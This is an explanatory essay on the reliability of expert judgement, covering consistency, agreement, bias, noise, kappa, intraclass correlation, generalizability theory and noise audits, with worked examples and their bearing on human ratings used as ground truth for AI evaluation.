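# Are the most skilled judges also the most consistent? The reliability of expert judgement and its use as ground truth for AI

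## What does it mean for a judge to be consistent, and what does it mean to be skilled?

The reliability of expert judgement is the extent to which experts who look at the same evidence come to the same answer. Researchers study it in medicine, law, forecasting, wine judging and other fields. They measure it by asking one expert to judge the same thing twice, or by asking several experts to judge it once each. Neither method measures whether the experts are right, because a radiologist can misread an X-ray the same way twice, and all the radiologists in a department can make the same mistake.

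Both kinds of variation can be large. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, describes software developers who estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take. Their two estimates differed by 71% on average. The excerpt also cites a study of US asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%. Cases were assigned to judges at random, so differences in how deserving the applicants were are unlikely to explain the gap.

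In everyday speech, people use words like "reliable" and "consistent" for several different properties. Those properties need separate names before we can test the natural assumption that the experts who repeat their own judgements most closely are also right most often.

### Terms

A judge (or rater) is a person who assigns a score, category, ranking or probability to a case. A case can be anything the person judges, such as an X-ray, a wine, a forecasting question or an answer from an AI system. A magistrate who sets bail is a judge in this sense, and so is a teacher who marks an essay.

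Intra-rater reliability, or simply consistency, is the extent to which one judge gives the same judgement to the same case on two occasions. The case has to be the same in every respect that matters, so a physician who changes a diagnosis after seeing a new blood test has not been inconsistent. The judge should also not remember the first answer, since a judge who recognises the case can repeat that answer without judging the case again. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different judges give the same judgement to the same case.

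People also call someone consistent when their opinions fit together logically, which is called coherence. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain is incoherent, because the two figures should add up to 100%. But if she gives the same two figures when she sees the same charts again, she is still perfectly consistent in the sense of repeating her judgements.

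Accuracy is how close a judgement comes to the truth or to the eventual outcome. Skill is a judge's accuracy over many cases, measured against a standard that does not depend on the judge's own opinion or standing. Ground truth is the set of answers that people treat as correct when they score a judge or an AI system. Sometimes those answers come from a laboratory test or a recorded event. Often they are only other experts' ratings, which stand in for the truth and are called reference labels.

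Errors come in two sorts. Bias is error that goes the same way on average across cases, as when an examiner marks everybody too harshly. Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, whether it arises within one judge or between several. Discrimination, finally, is how far a judge's responses differ between cases that really differ. (The word has nothing to do with prejudice here.)

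### Four judges and four trees

Suppose three foresters, Ada, Ben and Cleo, estimate the heights of four trees by eye, and estimate them again a month later. Somebody then climbs the trees and measures them with a tape. All the numbers below are invented and are in metres.

| Tree | True height | Ada, 1st visit | Ada, 2nd visit | Ben, 1st visit | Ben, 2nd visit | Cleo, 1st visit | Cleo, 2nd visit |
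|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 19 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 23 | 23 | 15 | 21 |
| 4 | 22 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 27 | 26 | 18 |

Ada is consistent and accurate. Her two estimates of each tree are always within a metre of each other and within a metre of the truth.

Ben repeats every figure exactly on his second visit, which makes him more consistent than Ada, but every figure is five metres too high. His error is entirely bias. His estimates still have some value, because they put the trees in the right order, and anyone who knew about the error could subtract five metres to get the exact heights. But nobody can discover the error without checking his figures against the tape measure.

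Cleo is erratic but right on average. Her two estimates of the same tree differ by six to eight metres, and on her first visit she estimates that the second tree is taller than the third. Yet her two estimates average to the true height of every tree, so she has no bias. In practice, errors would seldom cancel this neatly without many more visits. A landowner who hires her for one afternoon gets figures that are three or four metres out. Her average error is 3.75 metres, while Ben's is five, so Ben is both the most consistent forester in the table and the least accurate. The definitions allow this combination, though four invented trees cannot show how often it occurs among real experts.

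The fourth judge, Dan, has no column in the table because he writes down 16 metres for every tree on both visits. He is perfectly consistent. He also has no bias, since the four trees average 16 metres in height, and his average miss is four metres, which is again smaller than Ben's. But he lacks discrimination, the ability to tell taller trees from shorter ones, so his estimates are useless to a landowner who wants to know which tree to fell first.

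Real judges can gradually become like Dan without noticing. A teacher can give nearly every essay a B, and a doctor can call nearly every scan normal. If most scans are normal, the doctor will be right most of the time, so a high share of correct answers doesn't prove that the doctor can tell normal scans from abnormal ones.

Discrimination requires that differences in a judge's responses follow differences between the cases. Cleo's figures vary a great deal, but the variation does not show discrimination. She gives the first tree 6 metres on one visit and 14 on the other, a wider gap than the real difference between the two trees.

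Agreement between judges is different from both accuracy and each judge's consistency with themselves. On the first visit, Ada and Ben differ by five metres on every tree, although each almost always repeats their own judgements. If a forester with Ben's habits replaced Ada, inter-rater agreement would rise but the group's accuracy would fall.

### Skill is not experience or reputation

The results in the table don't depend on who the foresters are. Experience, credentials and reputation are reasons to expect skill, but they don't measure it. Ben could have thirty years' experience, a doctorate and the respect of all his colleagues, and his height estimates would still be five metres too high.

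Research on experts has not always kept to this distinction. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that some studies choose experts by peer nomination, based on credentials or reputation, and then examine how they reason. But a person can reason impeccably in a way that is unrelated to performance. Their example is the astrologer. An astrologer may read the same chart the same way every time and read different charts differently, so he is both consistent and discriminating. His judgements are still worse than Ben's. Ben's figures at least rise and fall with the trees, but the astrologer's readings are unrelated to anything in his clients' lives, so no subtraction could correct them.

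Larrick and Feiler count superior, reproducible performance among the elements of expertise, though they note that not every researcher includes it. "Reproducible" here means that the expert does well again on new cases, which a judge could in principle do without being very good at giving the same answer to the same case twice.

Experience seems to build skill more in some fields than in others. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists studies that found inaccurate predictions among parole officers, court judges, investment managers and politicians. It contrasts these groups with meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers whose probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The usual explanation is feedback. Meteorologists learn within a day whether it rained, whereas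 a parole board that keeps a prisoner inside never learns what he would have done if released, so its members can go for decades without discovering their errors.

People can also be skilled without the usual credentials. In forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, thousands of people gave probabilities for geopolitical events, and each year the organisers named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". Most superforecasters had postgraduate degrees, but in fields such as pharmacy, law and photography. None specialised in the subjects of the questions, which were too varied for anyone to master. Yet they did roughly 30% better than US intelligence analysts on the same questions, according to a comparison that Mellers and colleagues cite.

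### Einhorn's condition

If titles and years of service are poor evidence, we need a way to assess the judgements themselves. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed one in 1974, arguing that an expert who cannot reproduce a judgement has little claim to expertise. When a pathologist calls a slide malignant in March and benign in May, at least one verdict is wrong, and an observer can tell this without knowing any pathology.

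The standard answer is that reproducibility is necessary for expertise but not sufficient, because anyone can reproduce a judgement by giving the same one to every case, as Dan does. For this reason, the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau (2003) also required discrimination. Mellers and colleagues combined the two demands, saying that a domain expert should at least judge similar cases similarly and different cases differently. Dan fails this test because he doesn't distinguish between cases, and someone who gave random numbers would fail because similar cases would get different judgements. But Ben does very well on the test and the astrologer also passes, so even meeting both demands is not sufficient for expertise.

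However, "necessary" cannot mean perfect repetition. Ada's answers change by a metre on two of the four trees, so a rule that demanded identical answers would exclude her and keep Ben and Dan. Cleo is a harder case. Any single estimate of hers is poor, but averaging her estimates can recover the truth, so it would be odd to say that she knows nothing about trees. Einhorn's condition is easier to defend as a matter of degree: the less a judge's answers repeat, the less anyone should rely on any single one.

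Einhorn also treated agreement between experts as a sign of expertise. But people may agree on a poor answer, particularly if they had the same teachers or use the same shortcut. For example, two foresters with Ben's training would agree on their figures to the metre.

### When nobody can check

The relationship between consistency and skill matters mainly because people most often turn to experts when they have no other way to find out the truth. When the truth is available, it is better to measure skill directly and ignore consistency.

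Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the problem with a shooting range. Four teams of five people each fire at a target, one shot per person. Team A's shots cluster tightly on the bull's-eye. Team B's cluster just as tightly, but off to one side. Team C's scatter widely around the centre, and Team D's scatter widely around a point away from it. From the back of the targets, where the holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not, anyone can still see that C and D are noisy. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that one can measure noise without knowing the right answer. But nobody looking at the back can tell which of A and B hit the bull's-eye.

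The scatter on their targets is between people, but the same reasoning applies to one person who judges the same thing twice. Without the column of true heights in the table, Ben looks slightly better than Ada. Their figures differ by about five metres, so at least one of them must be wrong, but we can't tell which. Cleo looks like the worst of the three, although she is nearer the truth than Ben. Only Dan's figures are recognisably wrong, and only to someone who already knows that the trees are not all the same height.

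In many professions, the quality of judgements matters but there is often no "gold standard", or known correct answer, to check them against. Mellers and colleagues give the examples of a physician's diagnosis, an instructor's grade and a judge's sentence. They call consistency and discrimination "silver standards", to use when nothing better is available. A gold standard can be missing for different reasons. The outcome of a long-range forecast will not be known for years. Finding out what a suspicious shadow on a scan is may require an operation that no one would perform merely to grade the radiologist. It is doubtful that there is a correct sentence for a burglary, and if there isn't, we can still speak of noise in sentencing but hardly of skill in the strict sense.

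Mellers and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which Skånér, Strender and Bring asked 27 general practitioners to estimate the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases based on real patients. Five of the cases appeared twice. The researchers could not obtain the patients' eventual outcomes, so there was no answer key. The doctor's two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other in 62% of the repeats, 11 to 20 points apart in 25%, and more than 20 points apart in 13%. A doctor who moves from 30% to 55% on an unchanged patient has given at least one bad estimate. But the most consistent doctors were not necessarily the best at recognising heart failure, because a doctor who answered close to 50% every time would also have been very consistent.

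The same problem now affects the testing of AI systems, because many of the tasks developers most want to test have no answer key. In *TASTE*, a test of how well AI models judge proposals for safety research, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) write that human judgement has to serve as ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to verify, although humans often disagree. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the experts who wrote the tasks by their experience and résumés, followed by an interview and a quiz. The professionals who graded the results agreed with one another 71% of the time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), AI models that rated the importance of points in reviews of scientific papers agreed with each other much more than human scientists did, but the study has no direct evidence on whether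 the models' shared standard is nearer to the truth or further from it.

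## How is variation within and between judges measured?

A test of a judge's consistency works only if the judge does not recognise the repeated cases.

### Hidden repeats

Researchers therefore disguise repeated cases by mixing them with many others, changing the order, and removing identifying details, such as a patient's name or file number. In *Layman versus Professional Musician*, for instance, listeners rated the accuracy of 166 musical recordings on a nine-point scale, in one of five shuffled orders, and rated them all again 8 to 15 days later. Few people could remember their ratings of so many similar recordings.

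Some repeated cases are easier to recognise than others. *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (2017) examined wine tastings in which judges unknowingly tasted the same wine more than once. How consistent the judges appeared depended partly on how much the repeated wine differed from the rest. A sweet wine among dry ones is easy to recognise and to rank in the same place, so ranking it the same way twice is weak evidence that a judge is consistent.

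No interval between the two judgements suits every study. After a short interval the judge may remember the case, and after a long one the judge may judge differently for good reasons, such as new training or diagnostic criteria. Days may be enough for cases that look alike, while memorable ones may need months. Researchers can check whether judges remember cases by repeating some sooner than others, or by asking the judges afterwards whether they recognised any.

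Judges who know that someone is checking their agreement may also rate differently. *Rating, Judges and Fairness* (Linacre, 1998) describes panels in which two judges rate every performance, and a third rates it if their scores differ by more than one point. Judges who disagree too often risk losing their place, so they avoid the ends of the scale when in doubt. Their ratings then look very reliable, but Linacre considers this illusory because it results from the rule on disagreement.

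Measuring one judge's consistency with useful precision takes many repeated cases. If a doctor changes her answer on 2 of 10 repeated cases, her observed flip rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 51%. With 10 changes in 50 cases, the interval narrows to between 11% and 33%, and with 20 in 100 it is 13% to 29%. A researcher needs about 200 repeated cases from each doctor to distinguish reliably between one who flips on 10% of cases and one who flips on 20%.

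Numerical ratings carry more information than categories, so they need fewer repeats. But with ten pairs of ratings, a judge's typical error may still be anywhere from roughly 30% smaller to 75% larger than estimated. With fifty pairs, the range narrows to about 16% smaller to 24% larger. In the heart-failure experiment described earlier, 27 doctors each judged five cases twice. The resulting 135 pairs are enough to describe the doctors as a group, but five pairs per doctor are far too few to tell which doctor was the most consistent.

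The same limits apply when the judge is an AI model. In *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), the AI model Opus scored identical banking presentations twice. In one round the reliability coefficient was 0.77, where 1 is perfect. A common guideline calls this "good", but its interval extended down to 0.31. Most of the shift in scores between the two passes came from a single session, as if presentations graded together shared the same offset. The study had only two such shifts, so the evidence is thin, but it is a reason to spread repeats over several sessions.

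### Measures for one judge

When the judgements are categories, the simplest measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = cases that change category / cases judged twice

The flip rate, the share of repeats on which a judge's answer changes, is easy to explain and suits yes-or-no decisions such as whether to operate. But it counts a change from "benign" to "probably benign" the same as a change from "benign" to "malignant", and it doesn't correct for answers that match by chance. A doctor who ignores the scans and calls a random 5% of them abnormal will flip on only 9.5% of repeats (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), because two random answers will usually both be "normal".

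For numerical ratings, researchers often report the test-retest correlation:

r = covariance of first and second ratings / (SD of first ratings × SD of second ratings)

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. A correlation of 1 means that the second set of ratings follows the first in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. For the foresters in the previous section, Ben's correlation is 1.00, Ada's is 0.99 and Cleo's is 0.20. Dan's is undefined because he writes down 16 metres for every tree, so his ratings have no spread and the formula divides by zero.

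The correlation does not change when every estimate shifts by the same amount. If Ada added three metres to every estimate on her second visit, her correlation would still be 0.99. The correlation is therefore most useful when only the ranking or relative spacing of the cases matters.

The within-judge standard deviation measures inconsistency in the units of the judgement itself:

within-judge SD = √(sum of squared differences between first and second ratings / 2n)

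Here n is the number of repeated cases, and the 2 is there because each difference includes the errors of two judgements. Ada's within-judge SD is 0.5 metres and Cleo's is 5.3. Ben's and Dan's are both zero, since the SD doesn't reflect bias or discrimination. It is also a single average, so it doesn't show whether a judge is steady on short trees and erratic on tall ones.

The within-judge standard deviation (SD) is the best measure for deciding how much to trust a single rating. In *Better Deck or Different Judge?*, the differences between the two scores a judge gave the same presentation had an SD of 4.05 points. Dividing by √2 gives a within-judge SD of about 2.9. Two scores from the same judge for an unchanged presentation should fall within 7.9 points of each other about 95% of the time (1.96 × 4.05). If a revised presentation scores five points higher than the original, the revision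 may have made no difference.

### Agreement and chance

Percent agreement, the two-judge counterpart of the flip rate, is the share of cases that both judges put in the same category. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, warns that percent agreement can be misleadingly high when most cases belong to one category. Some researchers also count ratings one point apart as agreement, which makes disagreement so difficult on a four-point scale that Stemler would be surprised to see a figure below 90%.

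The usual correction for chance is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two judges would agree if each kept their own proportions of "yes" and "no" but distributed the answers at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance. The formula also works for one judge's first and second answers.

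Kappa can produce a result that looks absurd. Suppose two raters examine 100 cases as follows:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Rater A: no | 5 | 90 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

Two raters judge 100 cases and agree on 90, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each says "no" 95% of the time, so by chance both would say "no" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of cases and both would say "yes" in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Chance agreement is therefore 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If the raters had agreed on 45 "yes" cases and 45 "no" cases, and each had said "yes" to five of the other ten, observed agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

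Statisticians call this combination of 90% agreement and a low kappa the kappa paradox. The low kappa is partly justified, because the raters never agreed on a "yes". If "yes" means cancer, they agreed only on patients whom both considered healthy, and the table contains no evidence that they can recognise the same tumours.

But kappa can also fall when nothing about the raters has changed. If two radiologists each detect 90% of tumours and correctly clear 90% of healthy patients, and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of scans, however common tumours are. Yet their kappa is 0.64 if half the patients have tumours and 0.25 if 5% do. On a widely used scale that Stemler cites, values above 0.60 are "substantial" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", so the same two radiologists would go from substantial agreement to below moderate if they moved to a hospital where tumours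 were rarer. Stemler therefore says that kappas from two studies are comparable only if the categories are equally common in both.

Kappa is still useful for unordered categories when one of them dominates, but researchers should report the full table with it. They can also report agreement on "yes" and "no" separately. In the table above, agreement on "yes" is 0 and agreement on "no" is 0.95 (180 of the 190 "no" answers matched the other rater's).

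Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. Weighted kappa, for ordered categories, counts larger gaps more heavily:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted chance disagreement)

Suppose two pathologists grade 100 tumours from 1 to 3 and disagree on 20 of them, always by one grade. Another two also disagree on 20, but each time, one says grade 1 and the other says grade 3. If all four use the grades in the same proportions (35, 30 and 35), both pairs have an unweighted kappa of 0.70. Weighted kappa is commonly calculated by weighting disagreements by the square of the gap between grades, which gives 0.86 for the first pair and 0.43 for the second. Weighting by the gap itself gives 0.78 and 0.56. Researchers who choose the weights are deciding how bad each kind of disagreement is, and they should do so before they see the results.

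Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, generalises the idea:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of judges and with missing ratings, so it is convenient when many raters have each labelled only some of the cases. Researchers can use it for categories, ranks or numbers by changing how they define the distance between two answers. It calculates chance agreement from all the judges' pooled ratings, so it does not show whether one judge is stricter than the rest. It is also subject to the paradox, and is again about −0.05 for the 100 cases above.

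### The intraclass correlation

The standard measure for numerical ratings by several judges is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the cases. It has several versions, which can give very different results for the same ratings.

One choice is whether a judge's general strictness counts as error. The agreement version counts it:

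ICC (agreement) = case variance / (case variance + judge variance + residual variance)

The consistency version leaves it out:

ICC (consistency) = case variance / (case variance + residual variance)

"Consistency" here means that different judges' estimates show the same differences between cases, not that one judge repeats the same answer. On the first visit, each of Ben's estimates is exactly five metres above Ada's, so their ICC is 1.00 in the consistency version and 0.68 in the agreement version.

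The agreement version is right when the number itself matters, as with a drug dose or a pass mark. The consistency version is suitable when only the ranking matters and the same judges rate every case. If different judges rate different cases, strictness affects the ranking too, because one candidate may get a strict examiner and another a lenient one. Stemler notes that adding two points corrects the scores of a judge who always marks two points low, but isn't enough if the judge also uses less of the scale than the others.

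The other choice is whether to measure the reliability of a single judge or of a panel's average. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) reports both for nearly 90,000 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders. The ICC for one reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. For the average of all of an application's reviewers, usually three to five people, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. A reader who mistakes the panel figures for the single-reviewer figures will think that individual reviewers are at least twice as reliable as they are.

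Different coefficients can give very different impressions of the same judges. In *Measuring Judge Agreement for a High School Diving Competition*, McGee and Cao analysed five judges who scored dives from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was between 0.1 and 0.4 in each round, while the ICC was between 0.9 and 0.99. Kappa treats scores of 5.0 and 5.5 as a complete disagreement, whereas the ICC treats them as nearly the same. The version of the ICC they used also ignores differences in strictness, although one judge tended to score lower than the others. For half-point scores on a long scale, the ICC is closer to what most people mean by agreement.

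### A narrow range of cases

Correlations and ICCs describe judges and cases together. In the simplest situation,

reliability = case variance / (case variance + error variance)

so a narrower range of cases lowers the figure even if the judges are exactly as precise as before. Suppose a teacher's marks contain random error with an SD of 2. If the essays differ in quality with an SD of 3, reliability is 9 / (9 + 4) = 0.69. If a selective school sends essays that are all fairly good, with an SD of 1, reliability falls to 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20. A pile that ranges from hopeless to brilliant, with an SD of 6, raises it to 0.90. The teacher's error is the same in all three.

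Data from the Norwegian funders show this effect. Reviewers at the Foundation Dam were on average 0.54 points from their panel's mean on a seven-point scale, the smallest gap of the four funders. Yet Dam also had the lowest single-reviewer ICC, 0.18, because its scores had the narrowest spread (SD 0.84). The Kavli Trust had an average gap of 1.00 but a higher ICC, 0.26, because its scores were more spread out (SD 1.64). Kavli used only twelve reviewers, so its figures are less certain. Ranking the funders by ICC alone would suggest that Kavli's reviewers agreed more closely than Dam's, although their scores were on average almost twice as far from their panel's mean.

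Researchers should compare judges' correlations only when the judges have seen the same cases, or cases with a similar spread. Otherwise, a mediocre judge tested on obvious cases can look more reliable than a good judge tested on borderline ones. Reporting the within-judge SD alongside the correlation helps, because the SD does not depend directly on the range of the cases.

### Splitting the variation into its sources

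A single coefficient shows how much error there is but not where it comes from. Two examiners may disagree because one is stricter, because they value different things, or because one was tired, and each cause needs a different remedy. The older approach, classical test theory, divides a score into a true part and one undifferentiated error, as Brennan explains in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992). Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates that error by cause.

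Dividing the variance by source can reveal errors that a test-retest correlation misses. In *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, Shavelson (1991) uses invented data in which four observers time five soldiers doing tasks with a revolver on two occasions. The soldiers' total times, summed over all observers and tasks, correlate at 0.97 between the two occasions. But these totals hide disagreements between the observers about which soldiers were faster. Shavelson's variances imply a reliability of only about 0.41 for ranking the soldiers from one observer's timing of one task on one occasion.

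A smaller example, with invented marks, shows the whole calculation. Three teachers, Eva, Femi and Gita, each give the same four essays a mark out of 20, then mark them again a few months later without recognising them.

| Essay | Eva, 1st | Eva, 2nd | Femi, 1st | Femi, 2nd | Gita, 1st | Gita, 2nd | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
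| 3 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 17 | 17 | 13 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
| Mean | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 14 | 14 | 12 |

The essay means differ from the overall mean of 12 by −3, −2, 1 and 4. The squares of these differences add up to 30, and each mean is the average of six marks, so the sum of squares for essays is 6 × 30 = 180.

The teachers' means are 11, 11 and 14, which differ from 12 by −1, −1 and 2. The squares add up to 6, and each teacher gave eight marks, so the sum of squares for teachers is 48.

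The judge-by-case part is a teacher's particular reaction to a particular essay. The third essay averages 13 and Gita marks two points above average, so we would expect her to give it 15. She gives it 17 both times, which is two points more than her general generosity explains. We calculate this difference for all twelve combinations of teacher and essay, using the average of the two marks. The squared differences add up to 18, which we double to 36 because each average comes from two marks.

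The remaining variation comes from differences between a teacher's two marks for the same essay, such as the 10 and then 6 that Eva gives the second essay. The squares of these differences add up to 48, and half of that is 24.

We then divide each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent differences it is based on, to get a mean square. The teachers' means would differ a little even if all three were equally strict, because their reactions to particular essays and their momentary errors do not cancel out completely over four essays. To estimate the variance in strictness alone, we subtract the mean square for this leftover variation from the teachers' mean square, then divide by the number of marks in each teacher's mean. Brennan gives the equivalent formulas for more complicated designs.

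| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay (case) | 180 | 3 | 60 | (60 − 6) / 6 = 9 | 59% |
| Teacher (judge) | 48 | 2 | 24 | (24 − 6) / 8 = 2.25 | 15% |
| Teacher-by-essay (judge-by-case) | 36 | 6 | 6 | (6 − 2) / 2 = 2 | 13% |
| First against second mark (occasion) | 24 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 13% |
| Total | 288 | 23 | | 15.25 | 100% |

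So 59% of the variation in a single mark comes from the essays and 41% from the marking. If a school needs the absolute mark, the reliability of one mark from one teacher is 9 / 15.25 = 0.59, which is called the dependability coefficient. If the same teacher marks every essay and the school needs only a ranking, strictness does not count as error, and the reliability is 9 / 13 = 0.69, which is called the generalizability coefficient. Both are essentially forms of the ICC, as *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* points out.

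The essay variance of 9 measures differences in the average marks that essays would get from many such teachers, not differences in their true quality. If every teacher is impressed by long words, essays with long words will have higher averages, and all of that shared mistake will appear in the table as a difference between essays.

The occasion variance of 2 is also an average of 3 for Eva, 2 for Femi and 1 for Gita. Rast and Clayson (2026), in *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*, note that traditional generalizability theory assumes the same error variance throughout, and they propose a model that lets it differ between people and between conditions. Testing whether the most accurate judges are the most consistent requires a separate figure for each judge, and four repeated essays are far too few to estimate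 one.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* uses different names for these sources of variation. Level noise is the difference between judges' average ratings, such as Gita's generosity. Pattern noise is the variation in how judges respond to particular cases, such as her liking for the third essay. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's responses to the same case at different times.

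Level noise in the table is √2.25 = 1.5 marks, and occasion noise is √2, or 1.4 marks. Pattern noise depends on the definition. Hesselberg and colleagues treat occasion noise as a separate kind, which makes pattern noise 1.4 marks as well. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book's ideas to cancer treatment, makes occasion noise a part of pattern noise. On that definition pattern noise is √(2 + 2) = 2 marks, and it fits the book's equation for the total, which the authors call system noise:

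system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

For the teachers, this gives 1.5² + 2² = 6.25, so system noise is 2.5 marks.

A simpler way to estimate level noise is to take the SD of the judges' averages, as Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) do in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*. The teachers' averages of 11, 11 and 14 have an SD of 1.7, slightly more than 1.5, because this method includes the leftover variation that the table subtracts. The difference shrinks as each judge rates more cases. Measuring noise by the spread of all the ratings is a more serious mistake. Kejriwal and colleagues imagine every annotator labelling the same 60 sentences plausible and the same 40 implausible. The labels (1 for plausible and 0 for implausible) have an SD of 0.49, although the annotators agree completely.

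The book also has an equation that connects noise with accuracy. In an interview with Kahneman by Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, it reads:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose many valuers estimate the price of one house. Their estimates are £30,000 too high on average (the bias) and vary around that average with a standard deviation of £40,000 (the noise). In thousands of pounds, the mean squared error is 30² + 40² = 2,500, and its square root gives a typical error of about £50,000. Removing all the bias would reduce the typical error to £40,000, and removing all the noise would reduce it to £30,000.

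The equation holds exactly for repeated judgements of one case. With several cases, the split between bias and noise depends on whether we pool them. Dan's errors on the four trees are 6, 2, −2 and −6 metres. They average zero, so if we pool the trees he has no bias, and his mean squared error of 20 seems to be all noise. But Dan writes down the same figure every time. If we take one tree at a time, he has no noise, and all 20 comes from a different stable error on each tree.

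### Noise audits

An organisation can measure its system noise with a noise audit, in which several of its professionals judge the same cases independently. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), an article that preceded the book, describes audits at two financial firms. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 employees at one firm and 50 at the other spent half a day putting a dollar value on two to four of them. Everyone at a firm took part on the same day so that nobody could pass on information, and the researchers did not tell them that the exercise was about reliability.

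The researchers then calculated a noise index for each case:

noise index = difference between two employees' figures / average of the two figures

If one employee says $600 and another says $1,000, the index is their $400 difference divided by their $800 average, or 50%. The index averaged 48% across all pairs of employees at one firm and 60% at the other. Executives had expected differences of 5% to 10%.

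The later book describes an audit at an insurance company, where two underwriters who priced the same risk typically differed by about 55% of their average premium, so one premium was about three quarters higher than the other. When the authors asked 828 executives from various industries how much variation they would expect in similar expert judgements, the median answer was 10%, according to a passage quoted by Econlib.

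In an audit of this kind, each employee judges each case only once. If one underwriter asks for $9,000 and another for $16,000, they may have a lasting disagreement about that kind of risk, or either might have given a different figure the next day. An analyst can therefore estimate the sum of the judge-by-case variance (from lasting disagreements of this kind) and the occasion variance (from day-to-day changes) but cannot separate them, as a Council of Europe document on test reliability explains.

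We can see this by deleting the teachers' second marks. The same calculation on the first marks gives a variance of 8.7 for essays, 2.0 for teachers, and 4.0 for everything else. The full table shows that this 4.0 consists of 2 from lasting disagreement and 2 from momentary error (real data would match less neatly). But the first marks would look the same if the teachers had conflicting opinions that never changed, or if they had no distinct opinions and were merely erratic. The first marks also show no disagreement about the second essay, which all three teachers give 10, but over both occasions Eva's average for it is 8 and the others' is 11.

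A judge can reduce momentary error by judging the case again on another day and averaging the two answers. This does not reduce lasting disagreement between judges, because each judge will only repeat the same opinion. To reduce that disagreement, the organisation needs more judges or clearer criteria.

*Noise* argues that most noise comes from how judges respond to particular cases, and less from differences in their general strictness. Two large studies of scientific reviewing partly support this. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted the Norwegian grant scores for each reviewer's general strictness or leniency, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Their data cannot show how much of the remaining disagreement would recur if the same reviewers scored the same applications again.

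Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, tried to identify lasting differences between judges without having them rate the same paper twice. They analysed 239,521 expert ratings of published biomedical papers, along with tags the experts had added, such as "new finding" or "good for teaching". In a simple model, the judges' general strictness accounted for 26% of the variance and the papers for 18%. They then allowed the model to weight kinds of paper differently for each judge. These individual weightings accounted for 49.5% of the variance, strictness for 11.5%, and papers and journals together for 7%. When they shuffled the tags at random, the weightings' share fell to 0.6%, so the model's flexibility alone is unlikely to explain the result.

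The 49.5% still needs caution because most papers had only one rating and the judges chose the tags themselves. One judge may tag a paper as a new finding only if it seems exceptional, while another does so for almost any paper. In the model, this difference in tagging would appear as a difference in how the two judges value novelty. The study shows that judges differ in systematic ways, but it did not measure occasion noise, because the judges did not rate the same paper twice.

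### Averaging several judgements

Averaging reduces noise, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If r is the reliability of one judge and k is the number of judges, then

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one judge has a reliability of 0.50, the average of four such judges has a reliability of (4 × 0.50) / (1 + 3 × 0.50) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.80. Averaging preserves the differences between cases but reduces the variance of the independent errors to a quarter.

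Hesselberg and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, to calculate how many reviewers each Norwegian funder would need for their average score to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good". The Norwegian Cancer Society, where a single reviewer's reliability was 0.29, would need 8 reviewers per application, and Dam, where it was 0.18, would need 14. Both funders used fewer than five.

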